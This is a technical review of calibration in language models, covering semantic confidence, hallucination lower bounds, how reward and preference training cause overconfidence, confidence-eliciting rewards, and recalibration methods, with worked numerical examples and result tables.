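In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues proposed an explanation of when language models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers. They start with a function B that sorts all possible answers to a question into classes. If p(z) is the probability that the model writes the text z, the probability of class k is

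π(k) = the sum of p(z) over all texts z that B assigns to class k.

The semantic confidence is the largest of these probabilities. A model has semantic calibration if, among questions with a semantic confidence of 70%, the top class contains the correct answer 70% of the time. Lamb and others had used the same kind of confidence in a workshop paper, *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*. Semantic entropy, a related measure of uncertainty, uses similar classes.

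The table shows an invented example in which the model can give only four answers. The last column belongs to a correction explained below.

| Answer | Class | Probability | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | 40% | 34.3% |
| It's Canberra | Canberra | 30% | 25.7% |
| It's Sydney | Sydney | 20% | 26.7% |
| Sydney | Sydney | 10% | 13.3% |

No single text has a probability above 40%, but the semantic confidence is 70%. A real model can write too many texts for their probabilities to be summed, so researchers estimate the semantic confidence by sampling many answers and counting how often each class occurs.

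B can also group answers by properties other than meaning, such as length or language. For multiple-choice questions, it can extract the letter of the answer, which gives the kind of calibration that Kadavath and colleagues measured. A model may be calibrated for some choices of B and not for others, and the theory is meant to predict which.

### Reweighting the classes

Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that is 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them. Its loss would fall if, on all such questions, it lowered the probability of every text in the top class until they added up to 60%. In the example this means multiplying the probabilities of both Canberra answers by 6/7 and those of both Sydney answers by 4/3. Averaged over the questions with 70% confidence, the cross-entropy of an answer falls by

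0.6 · log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023.

In general, the corrections are those described earlier for the top answer of an ordinary classifier, except that they multiply the probability of every text in the top class by e^τ before rescaling. The number τ lies between −1 and 1 and may depend on the semantic confidence. In the example, e^τ is 0.643. The two Canberra answers keep their relative probabilities, so their wording doesn't affect the calculation and the earlier result still applies. Semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such correction lowers the expected cross-entropy. The theorem holds for any function B, and an approximate version links small calibration errors to small possible reductions in loss.

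They also proved a version for the whole list of class probabilities, but they do not expect language models to be calibrated in this stronger sense. The corrections could depend on every entry in the list, and with many classes there are too many to learn.

### Correcting an answer before writing it

The corrections apply to complete answers, but a language model can only change the probability of its next token. To carry out a correction, it would have to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

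1 + (e^τ − 1) · g

and rescale. Here g is the probability that the answer will end up in the top class if the model writes that token next. The formula follows from averaging over continuations. A share g of them end in the top class and get the weight e^τ, and the rest keep a weight of 1.

In the example, g is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". It is 0.6 for "It's" because three fifths of the answers that begin this way name Canberra. The corresponding factors are 0.643, 1 and 0.786. After rescaling, the probability of starting with "Canberra" falls from 40% to 34.3%, while "Sydney" rises from 10% to 13.3% and "It's" from 50% to 52.4%.

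Before it writes anything, the model must therefore estimate its semantic confidence, which determines τ, and where each possible first token is likely to lead. This requires information about how its own answers are distributed, but not about which answer is correct. It seems easy for a question about the capital of Australia, but for a problem that takes ten lines of calculation, it may be impossible without doing the calculation.

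### What is proved and what is conjectured

Nakkiran and colleagues fully proved only one of the three steps in this explanation, the equivalence between calibration and local optimality. The other two are conjectures.

- **Pretraining leaves no easy correction unused.** This is the conjecture of Błasiok and colleagues about deep networks, applied to base models.
- **A correction is easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers over the classes.** In support, Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit can compute the corrected token probabilities from the original ones and the values of g. This shows that the correction is easy to represent. Whether gradient descent would find it is a separate question.

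Another gap is that a model could be locally optimal on its training text as a whole and still be overconfident about trivia, if it were underconfident about something else. Nakkiran and colleagues reply that a model which can recognise trivia questions can also learn a correction that applies only to them, so it should be calibrated on each kind of question it can recognise. Calibration of this kind is a form of multicalibration.

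The argument depends on the assumption that the questions resemble the training text and that the answers in that text are mostly correct. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA as a likely exception because it collects misconceptions that people often repeat. Kadavath and colleagues had nevertheless found large models well calibrated on TruthfulQA, though those models were shown the answer options.

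### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four datasets. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, and those in SimpleQA were selected to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. GSM8K contains primary-school maths problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level ones.

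Each prompt included five solved examples that set the style of the answer. The style was a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for maths only, a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. The researchers sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They extracted the final result automatically from most maths answers. For the rest, another language model shortened the answers and, for factual questions, also judged which ones meant the same. The researchers measured calibration with SmoothECE at a fixed width of 0.05.

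Counting samples slightly exaggerates confidence. If two answers are equally likely, the more frequent one makes up 56% of 50 samples on average. This bias makes models look less calibrated than they are, at least when they have no underconfidence to offset it.

Nearly all base models were well calibrated on all four datasets when they answered without a chain of thought, and calibration was about as good for full-sentence answers as for single words. Model size made no clear difference, and most models with fewer than a billion parameters were calibrated. A weak model can be calibrated because it can spread its answers widely, which keeps its confidence low.

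By contrast, larger models were better calibrated in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. This may be because small models handle the lettered format poorly, but neither study tested this explanation.

The base models also differed much less from each other than image classifiers do. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to training practice. Developers of language models monitor the loss on new text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the test loss starts to rise.

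### Preference tuning

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. The three versions of Mistral-7B mentioned earlier suggest which kind of training was responsible. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which continues training with cross-entropy on examples of instructions and good responses. The third had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

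The third model, trained with a preference loss that is not proper, was much worse calibrated than the other two. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration under such a loss, but it does not imply overconfidence either. The comparison also covers only one family of models. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues write that instruction tuning systematically breaks calibration. This comparison does not support so broad a claim, because supervised fine-tuning on instructions harmed calibration comparatively little.

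### Chain of thought

Chain of thought made the models miscalibrated on both maths datasets. Base models became underconfident, while post-trained models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2. The same base models were calibrated on these datasets when they answered immediately, so the maths itself did not cause the miscalibration.

The underconfidence arises because the most common answer can be right even when many samples are wrong. Semantic confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer, while accuracy depends only on whether that answer is right. If 60% of the chains reach the right answer and the rest reach various wrong answers, the most common answer is almost always right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern on GSM8K.

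Their theorem implies that some correction that makes the most common answer more likely would lower the loss of such a model. But the correction would have to begin with the first words of the reasoning, when the model can hardly predict which openings lead to which answer, so it cannot predict g in the formula. Chain of thought helps because it produces answers that the model could not have given immediately, which is also why the model cannot predict them in advance.

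*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite error, finding that longer chains of thought lead to overconfidence. It argues that one must measure the confidence of such models by asking them to state a probability, which differs from the share of samples that agree. Both findings can hold for the same model. If 60% of chains are right and each states 95% confidence, the stated confidence is 35 points too high, while the semantic confidence is up to 40 points too low.

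Stated and semantic confidence can also differ without long reasoning. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, cite the original study of SimpleQA, in which every tested model stated more confidence than its accuracy justified. On the same dataset, Nakkiran and colleagues' base models were calibrated when confidence was measured by sampling. Hu and colleagues use "semantic miscalibration" for any mismatch between a model's expressed confidence and its correctness, so their use of the term covers both stated and semantic confidence.

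Calibration errors may also depend on the chain of thought. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) takes a predictor of whether a model's response is correct and adjusts its probabilities for groups of responses with similar reasoning. On all four datasets, this gave better calibration within individual topics than a single adjustment for all responses, although the method did not use the topics. It was often about as good as adjusting for each topic directly.

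### Predicting calibration without correct answers

The test mentioned earlier, which used small add-ons and needed no correct answers, covered GSM8K and five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered in three styles, giving 15 settings.

For each setting, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and reduced each answer to its final result. They then trained an adapter, which adds parameters to the frozen model, to produce such results directly from the question. For chain of thought, the adapter had to predict the result that the reasoning would have reached, without generating the reasoning.

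They measured the gap between the adapter's cross-entropy on 2,000 held-out questions and the entropy of the model's own answers, which is the lowest loss any predictor could reach. For example, if a model's answers split 70 to 30 between two results, the entropy is 0.61, so an adapter with a loss of 0.65 has a gap of 0.04.

The gap was large with chain of thought and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. Chain of thought accounts for five of the 15 settings, so the correlation between gap and calibration error largely repeats a contrast that was already known. The smallest model is more interesting because the adapter's large gap correctly indicated that it was poorly calibrated, even though it was a base model and used no chain of thought, but this is one case on one dataset.

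### Objections and extensions in 2026

Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, report results that may conflict with the conjecture that pretraining makes every easy correction. They gave Qwen3.5 models logic puzzles whose answer was "true", "false" or "unknown", and took the answer text with the highest probability as the model's choice. On puzzles with unfamiliar vocabulary, the post-trained model with 9 billion parameters chose "unknown" in 999 of 1,000 cases and was right 33% of the time. In one of their examples, "unknown" has 86% of the three answers' combined probability, although the correct answer is "true".

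They then added one constant to the score of "true" and another to the score of "false", choosing the constants so that the three answers occurred equally often. This simple correction, which the model had not learned in training, raised the accuracy to 60%.

The theory does not cover this model, however, because it had been post-trained. Yan and colleagues also tested base versions. The base model with 4 billion parameters chose no better than chance, although a simple classifier could identify the right answer from the model's internal state in 97% of familiar puzzles and 75% of those with unfamiliar vocabulary. The information was therefore present, but the model may still have been calibrated, since a model that guesses among three answers is calibrated if its confidence is about a third.

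The format, which required each answer to end with a closing tag, may also be partly responsible. In the base model with 9 billion parameters, scoring only the labels identified the right answer in 63% of familiar puzzles, while scoring the full texts identified it in only 37%. A better test of the conjecture would measure the calibration of base models on questions in a more natural format, before and after adding such constants.

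Another limitation is that the theory predicts calibration only at temperature 1. If a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 84% and 16%, so a model that was calibrated at temperature 1 becomes overconfident. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) criticise methods that fix the sampling temperature in advance. They instead fit a temperature for the token probabilities, and judge the result by how well the semantic confidence is calibrated and how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

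*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tries to build semantic calibration into post-training without requiring the model to state its confidence. Its method samples several answers to each question and uses two rewards, one for correct answers and one for making agreement between the samples a sign of correctness.

All of these measurements depend on how the answers are grouped. If B puts "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" in different classes, a base model might still be calibrated over those classes, but its confidence would partly reflect how the dataset writes the name. It is unclear whether some pairs belong in the same class, such as "Seattle" and "Washington State" when the question is where somebody lives.

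In *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models*, Gruber, Walha and colleagues (2026) represent each answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, instead of sorting answers into sharp groups. They combine the embeddings of a model's answers into a density matrix, whose eigenvalues are never negative and add up to one, as probabilities do. If all the answers mean the same, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. If the answers are divided equally between two unrelated meanings, two eigenvalues are ½, and partly related meanings give values in between. The usual results about calibration do not apply to eigenvalues, so Gruber and colleagues derived new results and adapted temperature scaling to correct the eigenvalues.

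## Errors of calibrated language models and the effect of reward training (2023 to 2026)

A language model can be calibrated and still produce many false statements. Suppose someone asks a base model for the birthday of a person its training text never mentions. If the model gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365, its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is calibrated. But the date it writes is almost certainly wrong, and it looks like a correct answer. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

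### Facts that occur only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated base model must hallucinate at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors. They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from others, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday and where. Each document contains at most one such fact, and the n training documents are independent samples. The model writes documents without a prompt.

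Calibration here concerns how often the model writes a statement, rather than how often its answers are right. The statements that the model writes with probability z must also have an average probability of z in real text. A model that only repeated statements from its training data would fail this test, because it would give zero probability to new statements, which make up part of any new text.

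A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the share of new documents whose facts are missing from the training data. It is roughly the share of training documents whose fact appears in no other document. Suppose a million documents report what people had for lunch, and half of them report a lunch that no other document mentions. About half of new reports will then describe lunches missing from the training data, so about half of a calibrated model's output must describe such lunches too. The model cannot identify the few that took place among the many possible ones, so nearly all of its reports of them are false.

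Kalai and Vempala's bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

If there are 100,000 possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms in the example come to 0.01. A perfectly calibrated model therefore hallucinates in at least 49% of its reports.

The proof assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learned their habits could hallucinate less. The bound also does not predict errors in arithmetic or in facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of books and articles, so invented references must have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

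*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports controlled simulations in which the hallucination rate rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and, in some cases, halved its hallucination rate.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework has no real notion of truth, because it defines a fact as a statement that can occur in the kind of text used for training. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. Kalai and Vempala adopted the definition for convenience and noted that their results stay the same if the state of the world determines the facts.

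### Telling valid texts from errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to other kinds of errors by comparing writing a text with judging whether a text is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. The training text has distribution p and contains only valid texts, and the model has distribution m.

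They then set a test in which half of the texts are valid ones drawn from p and the other half are random errors from E. The model can serve as a classifier for this test if one accepts every text to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If A is the set of accepted texts, then

error rate of the model ≥ 2 · misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ, where δ = |m(A) − p(A)|.

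The proof only requires some bookkeeping.

1. Twice the misclassification rate is the probability, under p, of texts outside A, plus the share of errors that lie inside A.
2. The model gives each error inside A a probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors inside A is therefore no larger than the probability that the model writes one of them.
3. The probability of texts outside A is at most δ higher under p than under m. Under m, it consists of the errors outside A and the valid texts outside A. The latter have a probability of at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| together.
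4. Adding the two parts shows that twice the misclassification rate is at most the model's error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ.

The unknown birthday has one valid date and 364 possible errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is right about every error and wrong about the valid date, which gives a misclassification rate of one half. Since δ is zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

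The term δ measures calibration at a single threshold, so a small δ is a much weaker condition than calibration at every level of confidence. Kalai and colleagues explain why δ should be small after pretraining. They consider multiplying the probability of every text in A by s and rescaling. This is the earlier correction for the confidence in a top answer, with m(A) as the confidence, p(A) as the accuracy and log s in place of τ. The slope of the cross-entropy at s = 1 is therefore m(A) − p(A), so if δ is not zero, a slight change in s would lower the loss. If pretraining reaches local optimality, base models should be calibrated and also make errors of this kind.

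Kalai and colleagues' analysis also covers prompts and training text that sometimes contains "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a base model should still get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They proved that a calibrated model can come close to this rate, so the bound cannot be much higher.

### Abstaining and guessing

OpenAI states in its web article *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise writes "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, so by their theorem it must have a large δ. It writes "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text.

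But this is only miscalibration relative to the training text. The system's confidence in the answers it does give can still match its accuracy perfectly. The theorems therefore do not force a model to be overconfident or stop it from acting on its uncertainty. Both papers reprint OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, which the 2023 paper presents as an example of trading calibration for fewer hallucinations. The plots are weak evidence for this trade-off because they show confidence on multiple-choice questions, where overconfidence prevents no errors.

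Post-trained models could abstain, yet they often guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way that developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right improves the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that they examined used this kind of grading. They propose to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to announce this in the question. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

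p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs three points.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The models abstained more often when the penalty for errors was larger. But when a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. With a three-point penalty, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of its answers were right. The models were therefore overconfident even when told the penalty. The experiment does not show that benchmarks caused this overconfidence, since other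 parts of training could have the same effect.

Developers can also reward abstention during training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B one point for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and none for a wrong answer. After training, the model abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the others rose from 22% to 40%. This reward alone would be highest for a model that always abstained, but the training also penalized moving away from the original model, which limits how far a reward can change the model's probabilities.

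### How rewards change probabilities

With such a penalty, one can calculate the model that reward training aims for. Let π(y) be the base model's probability of answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and q(y) the new model's probability. Training maximises

Σ q(y) · r(y) − β · Σ q(y) · log(q(y)/π(y)),

where the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum is

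q\*(y) = π(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof. Solving the formula for r(y) and inserting the result into the objective turns it into β · log Z minus β times the divergence of q from q\*. The first part does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals q\*.

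Suppose a calibrated base model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3. If the reward for A is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, reward training multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4. This raises them from 7:3 to about 17:1, a probability of 0.945. If the reward reflects only how much people like the answer, A is still right in 70% of such cases, so the model is overconfident by 24.5 percentage points.

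*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets π as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as evidence. On this reading, the new probabilities are correct only if the reward changes the odds by as much as real evidence about the answer would. The usual choice of r and β does not ensure this.

Even an unbiased reward for correct answers causes overconfidence. If the model cannot distinguish questions where A is right from those where B is right, answering A earns 0.7 points on average and answering B earns 0.3, so A has an advantage of 0.4. The table shows the optimum for two values of β.

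| | Probability of A | Accuracy of sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 58% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.84 | 64% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 70% |

When answer A is more likely to be right than answer B, a model that always answers A is right more often than one that sometimes answers B. Reward training that teaches a model to always answer A therefore works as intended, but the model's probabilities no longer match how often A is right.

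A single temperature may not restore calibration after reward training. A fixed reward advantage adds the same amount to the gap between two logits on every question, whereas temperature scaling divides the gap. In the example with an advantage of 1, a temperature of 3.4 brings the probability of 0.945 back to 0.7. An answer that started at 0.9 would rise to 0.985 and need a temperature of 1.9.

Experiments show a change in the same direction, although real training may stop before the optimum and some methods leave out the penalty. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training with a reward for correctness alone raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model also became overconfident on wrong answers.

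*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect of preference tuning. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, the tuned model tends to favor it by a wider margin. Xiao and colleagues argue that this exaggeration carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. Four tuned models had ECEs between 14% and 20%. The paper calls the problem universal, but these models were chosen partly for their poor calibration.

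### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If rewards can harm calibration, a different reward might improve it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write an answer followed by its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (c − y)².

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

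p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence c equals p, its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average if the stated confidence is 80%, and 0.60 if it is 100%.

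Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could earn the maximum of zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. An answer with an 80% chance of being right, stated with 80% confidence, would earn only −0.16 on average. Cross-entropy is also a proper loss, but replacing the squared error with it would again make wrong answers more rewarding in some cases. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer. The same is true of any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

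*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyzes pairs of functions that set the rewards for right and wrong answers at each stated confidence. When the optimal confidence to state is the true probability p that the answer is right, the slope of the expected reward in p equals the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at that confidence. For the squared error, this difference is 2p, which is never negative. For cross-entropy, it is 1 + log(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below 0.27, so making an answer less likely to be right in that range increases the expected reward.

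Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. The table also gives averages over six other datasets that the models had not trained on.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE (%) | Other datasets, accuracy (%) | Other datasets, ECE (%) |
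|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| The same, with a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0 | 7 | 53.9 | 24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |

After training with a reward for correctness, the model had an ECE equal to its error rate, which means its stated confidence was close to 100% on every answer. The base model's stated confidence was also far too high, but this result does not describe the probabilities it assigned to its answers. Pretraining does not directly train a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy.

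The combined reward removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. It did less to improve how well the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. That confidence had a squared loss of 0.21, compared with about 0.24 for a constant confidence of 62%.

The model also wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA was 9%. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write such an analysis reduced its ECE from 37% to 34%, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On unfamiliar datasets, the model trained with the combined reward still had an ECE of 21%, and its confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

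Two papers from September 2026 address a practical weakness of rewards for written confidence. Training can only reward the numbers a model writes. If the model almost always writes 95%, training is unlikely to move it to 40%, even when 40% would have been better. The formula for q\* has the same limitation, because an answer with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

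*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) teaches the model to express a wider range of confidences, based on its own sampled answers, before reward training begins. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) computes the confidence directly from the model instead of having it write a number, so the calibration loss can adjust the model by ordinary gradient descent, without a reward. In tests on mathematics and programming, this gave better accuracy and calibration than the other methods.

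### Restoring calibration after training

Many users cannot change a model's reward training because they have only the finished model. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using cross-entropy on the letter of the right answer. The ECE on similar questions fell to between 2.4% and 6.5%, compared with 6.0% to 11.3% after temperature scaling. Accuracy rose slightly, and the models kept most of their gains from preference tuning. Adding a penalty on calibration error made little difference, as one would expect if returning to a proper loss is what restores calibration. On a different dataset, temperature scaling was slightly better for two models and fine-tuning was clearly better for the other two.

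Training on the text of the questions as well raised accuracy on similar questions by 17 to 23 percentage points, but the ECE stayed between 4.7% and 9.9% even with the extra penalty. Xiao and colleagues explain this by proposing a limit on the accuracy of a perfectly calibrated model, above which calibration and accuracy conflict. This limit cannot apply in general to confidence in the top answer, because a model that is right 83% of the time can state 83% confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated without changing its answers. The conflict must therefore come from the training method or from what the network can represent.

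Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, argue that a temperature fitted on one subject often fails on another. They fine-tune the model using a loss with adjustable temperatures, which they choose to make the predictions as spread out as possible while still fitting the training answers. They report that this works especially well on unfamiliar subjects. The method relies on the model being overconfident, since spreading out an underconfident model's predictions would worsen its calibration.

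All these corrections need questions with known answers. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the base model as a reference, since it is often better calibrated than the assistant made from it. In the paper's example, a calibrated reference always gives an event a probability of 50%. A second model gives it 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, or 40% on average. The second model cannot be calibrated, because the event must happen in half of all cases. The smallest correction that makes its average match the reference raises its two predictions to 20% and 80%. This lowers the average squared loss by 0.01, whatever the true frequencies in the two halves are.

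Kong and colleagues proved that a correction with a guaranteed benefit exists exactly when no possible pattern of outcomes would make both models calibrated. They then used MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, to test the method on three pairs of models. The table gives the ECE in percent.

| Model | Base | Assistant | Assistant after temperature scaling with known answers | Assistant after correction without answers |
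|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 12.7 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.1 | 25.3 | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 5.3 | 16.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

The corrected assistants were as accurate as before, and 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the base models. The weaker result for LLaMA seems to come from its base model, which provided little information because it gave low confidence to unusually many answers. An earlier method, which fits a temperature on questions where the base model and assistant agree, did better on LLaMA, with an ECE of 4.5%. Kong and colleagues' calculation grows with the number of possible outputs, so it suits multiple-choice questions better than free-form answers.

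## Calibrated outputs as measures of uncertainty (2017 to 2026)

People want calibrated probabilities so that they can act on them. Suppose a follow-up scan counts as a loss of 1 and missing a disease as a loss of 10. If a patient has the disease with probability p, skipping the scan has an average loss of 10p, so a doctor should order it whenever p is above 10%. Among patients to whom a calibrated network gives 20%, 20% have the disease, so the average loss is 2 if the doctor skips the scan and 1 if the doctor orders it. The same comparison works for every other prediction, so no rule based only on the network's output has a lower average loss than treating that output as the probability of disease.

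This holds for all users at once, whatever their loss functions. Each user's loss function defines a proper loss, which is the loss from the action the user would choose if they believed the prediction. The claim then follows from the earlier result, which Gopalan and colleagues credit to Foster and Vohra, that post-processing a perfectly calibrated model cannot lower its expected loss.

### Calibration measures for decisions

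Some users lose by trusting a miscalibrated model. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme, Schneider and Teng (2023) measure how much worse a user does by trusting the predictions than by always acting on the best single fixed probability, and take the largest shortfall over all users with bounded payoffs. In *Predict to Minimize Swap Regret for All Payoff-Bounded Tasks*, Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu (2024) use a stronger benchmark, a user who first applies the best possible correction to the predictions. Their measure, the calibration decision loss, is zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated.

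The table shows both measures for the earlier example of two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the values are rounded.

| Measure | Predicts 0.49 for label 0, 0.51 for label 1 | Predicts 0.51 for label 0, 0.49 for label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| smCE | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| ECE | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| U-calibration error | 0 | 0.5 |
| Calibration decision loss | 0.49 | 1 |

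Anyone who bets on the outcome that the second model rates more likely loses every time, and both decision measures reflect this. The measures give different results for the first model. Suppose a user can bet on either outcome for a payoff of 1 or take a safe payoff of 0.52. The model gives neither outcome more than a 51% chance, so the user always takes the safe payoff, even though correcting the predictions would make every bet win. The calibration decision loss counts this missed gain, but U-calibration doesn't, because a user with a fixed prediction of 0.5 would miss it too.

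ECE bounds both measures up to a constant factor, so a low ECE protects every user. But ECE can be too strict. Hu and Wu showed that a forecaster can make the calibration decision loss shrink almost as fast as 1/√T over T days, whatever the weather turns out to be, which is impossible for ECE. Both are hard to measure in practice. Gopalan and colleagues point out that no efficient method can estimate either of them from predictions and labels alone.

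### Grouping loss

Taking a calibrated prediction at face value is the best policy only for someone who knows nothing else about the case. Among the cases that receive a prediction of 0.7, half may have a true probability of 0.4 and half 1.0. The model is calibrated on these cases because their average true probability is 0.7. A user who acts whenever the prediction is above 0.5 acts in all of them and is wrong in 30%. Someone who could tell the two halves apart would act only in the cases with a true probability of 1.0 and be wrong in 20% of all the cases.

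Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, developed a way to detect this hidden spread, which Kull and Flach had named the grouping loss in 2015. It is one of two parts of the refinement error:

loss = calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

For squared loss, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same prediction. In the example it is 0.3², or 0.09. The irreducible loss comes from the randomness of the outcomes and averages 0.12, half of 0.4 · 0.6. The two add up to the model's loss of 0.21 on these cases. Reversible corrections such as temperature scaling cannot reduce the grouping loss, because they give all cases with the same prediction the same new prediction.

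The true probabilities are unknown, so one cannot compute the grouping loss directly, but one can find a lower bound by splitting the cases with the same prediction into regions. If one splits the cases with a prediction of 0.7 into two halves, and the event happens in 60% of one half and 80% of the other, the grouping loss at 0.7 is at least 0.1², or 0.01. Any variation in the true probabilities within each half would add to the loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues developed a procedure based on this method.

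1. Sort the held-out cases into bins by their predictions, and divide the cases in each bin into two sets.
2. On the first set, fit a decision tree that splits the bin into regions with different frequencies. For neural networks, the tree uses the features in the last hidden layer.
3. On the second set, measure the frequency in each region and compute the variance between regions.
4. Subtract the variance that chance would produce, and the variance that arises because each bin combines different predictions.

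The subtractions matter because chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.007 across many regions of 30 cases each, even if the true frequency were 0.7 in every region. That is nearly as much as the variance from the real spread in the 60% and 80% example.

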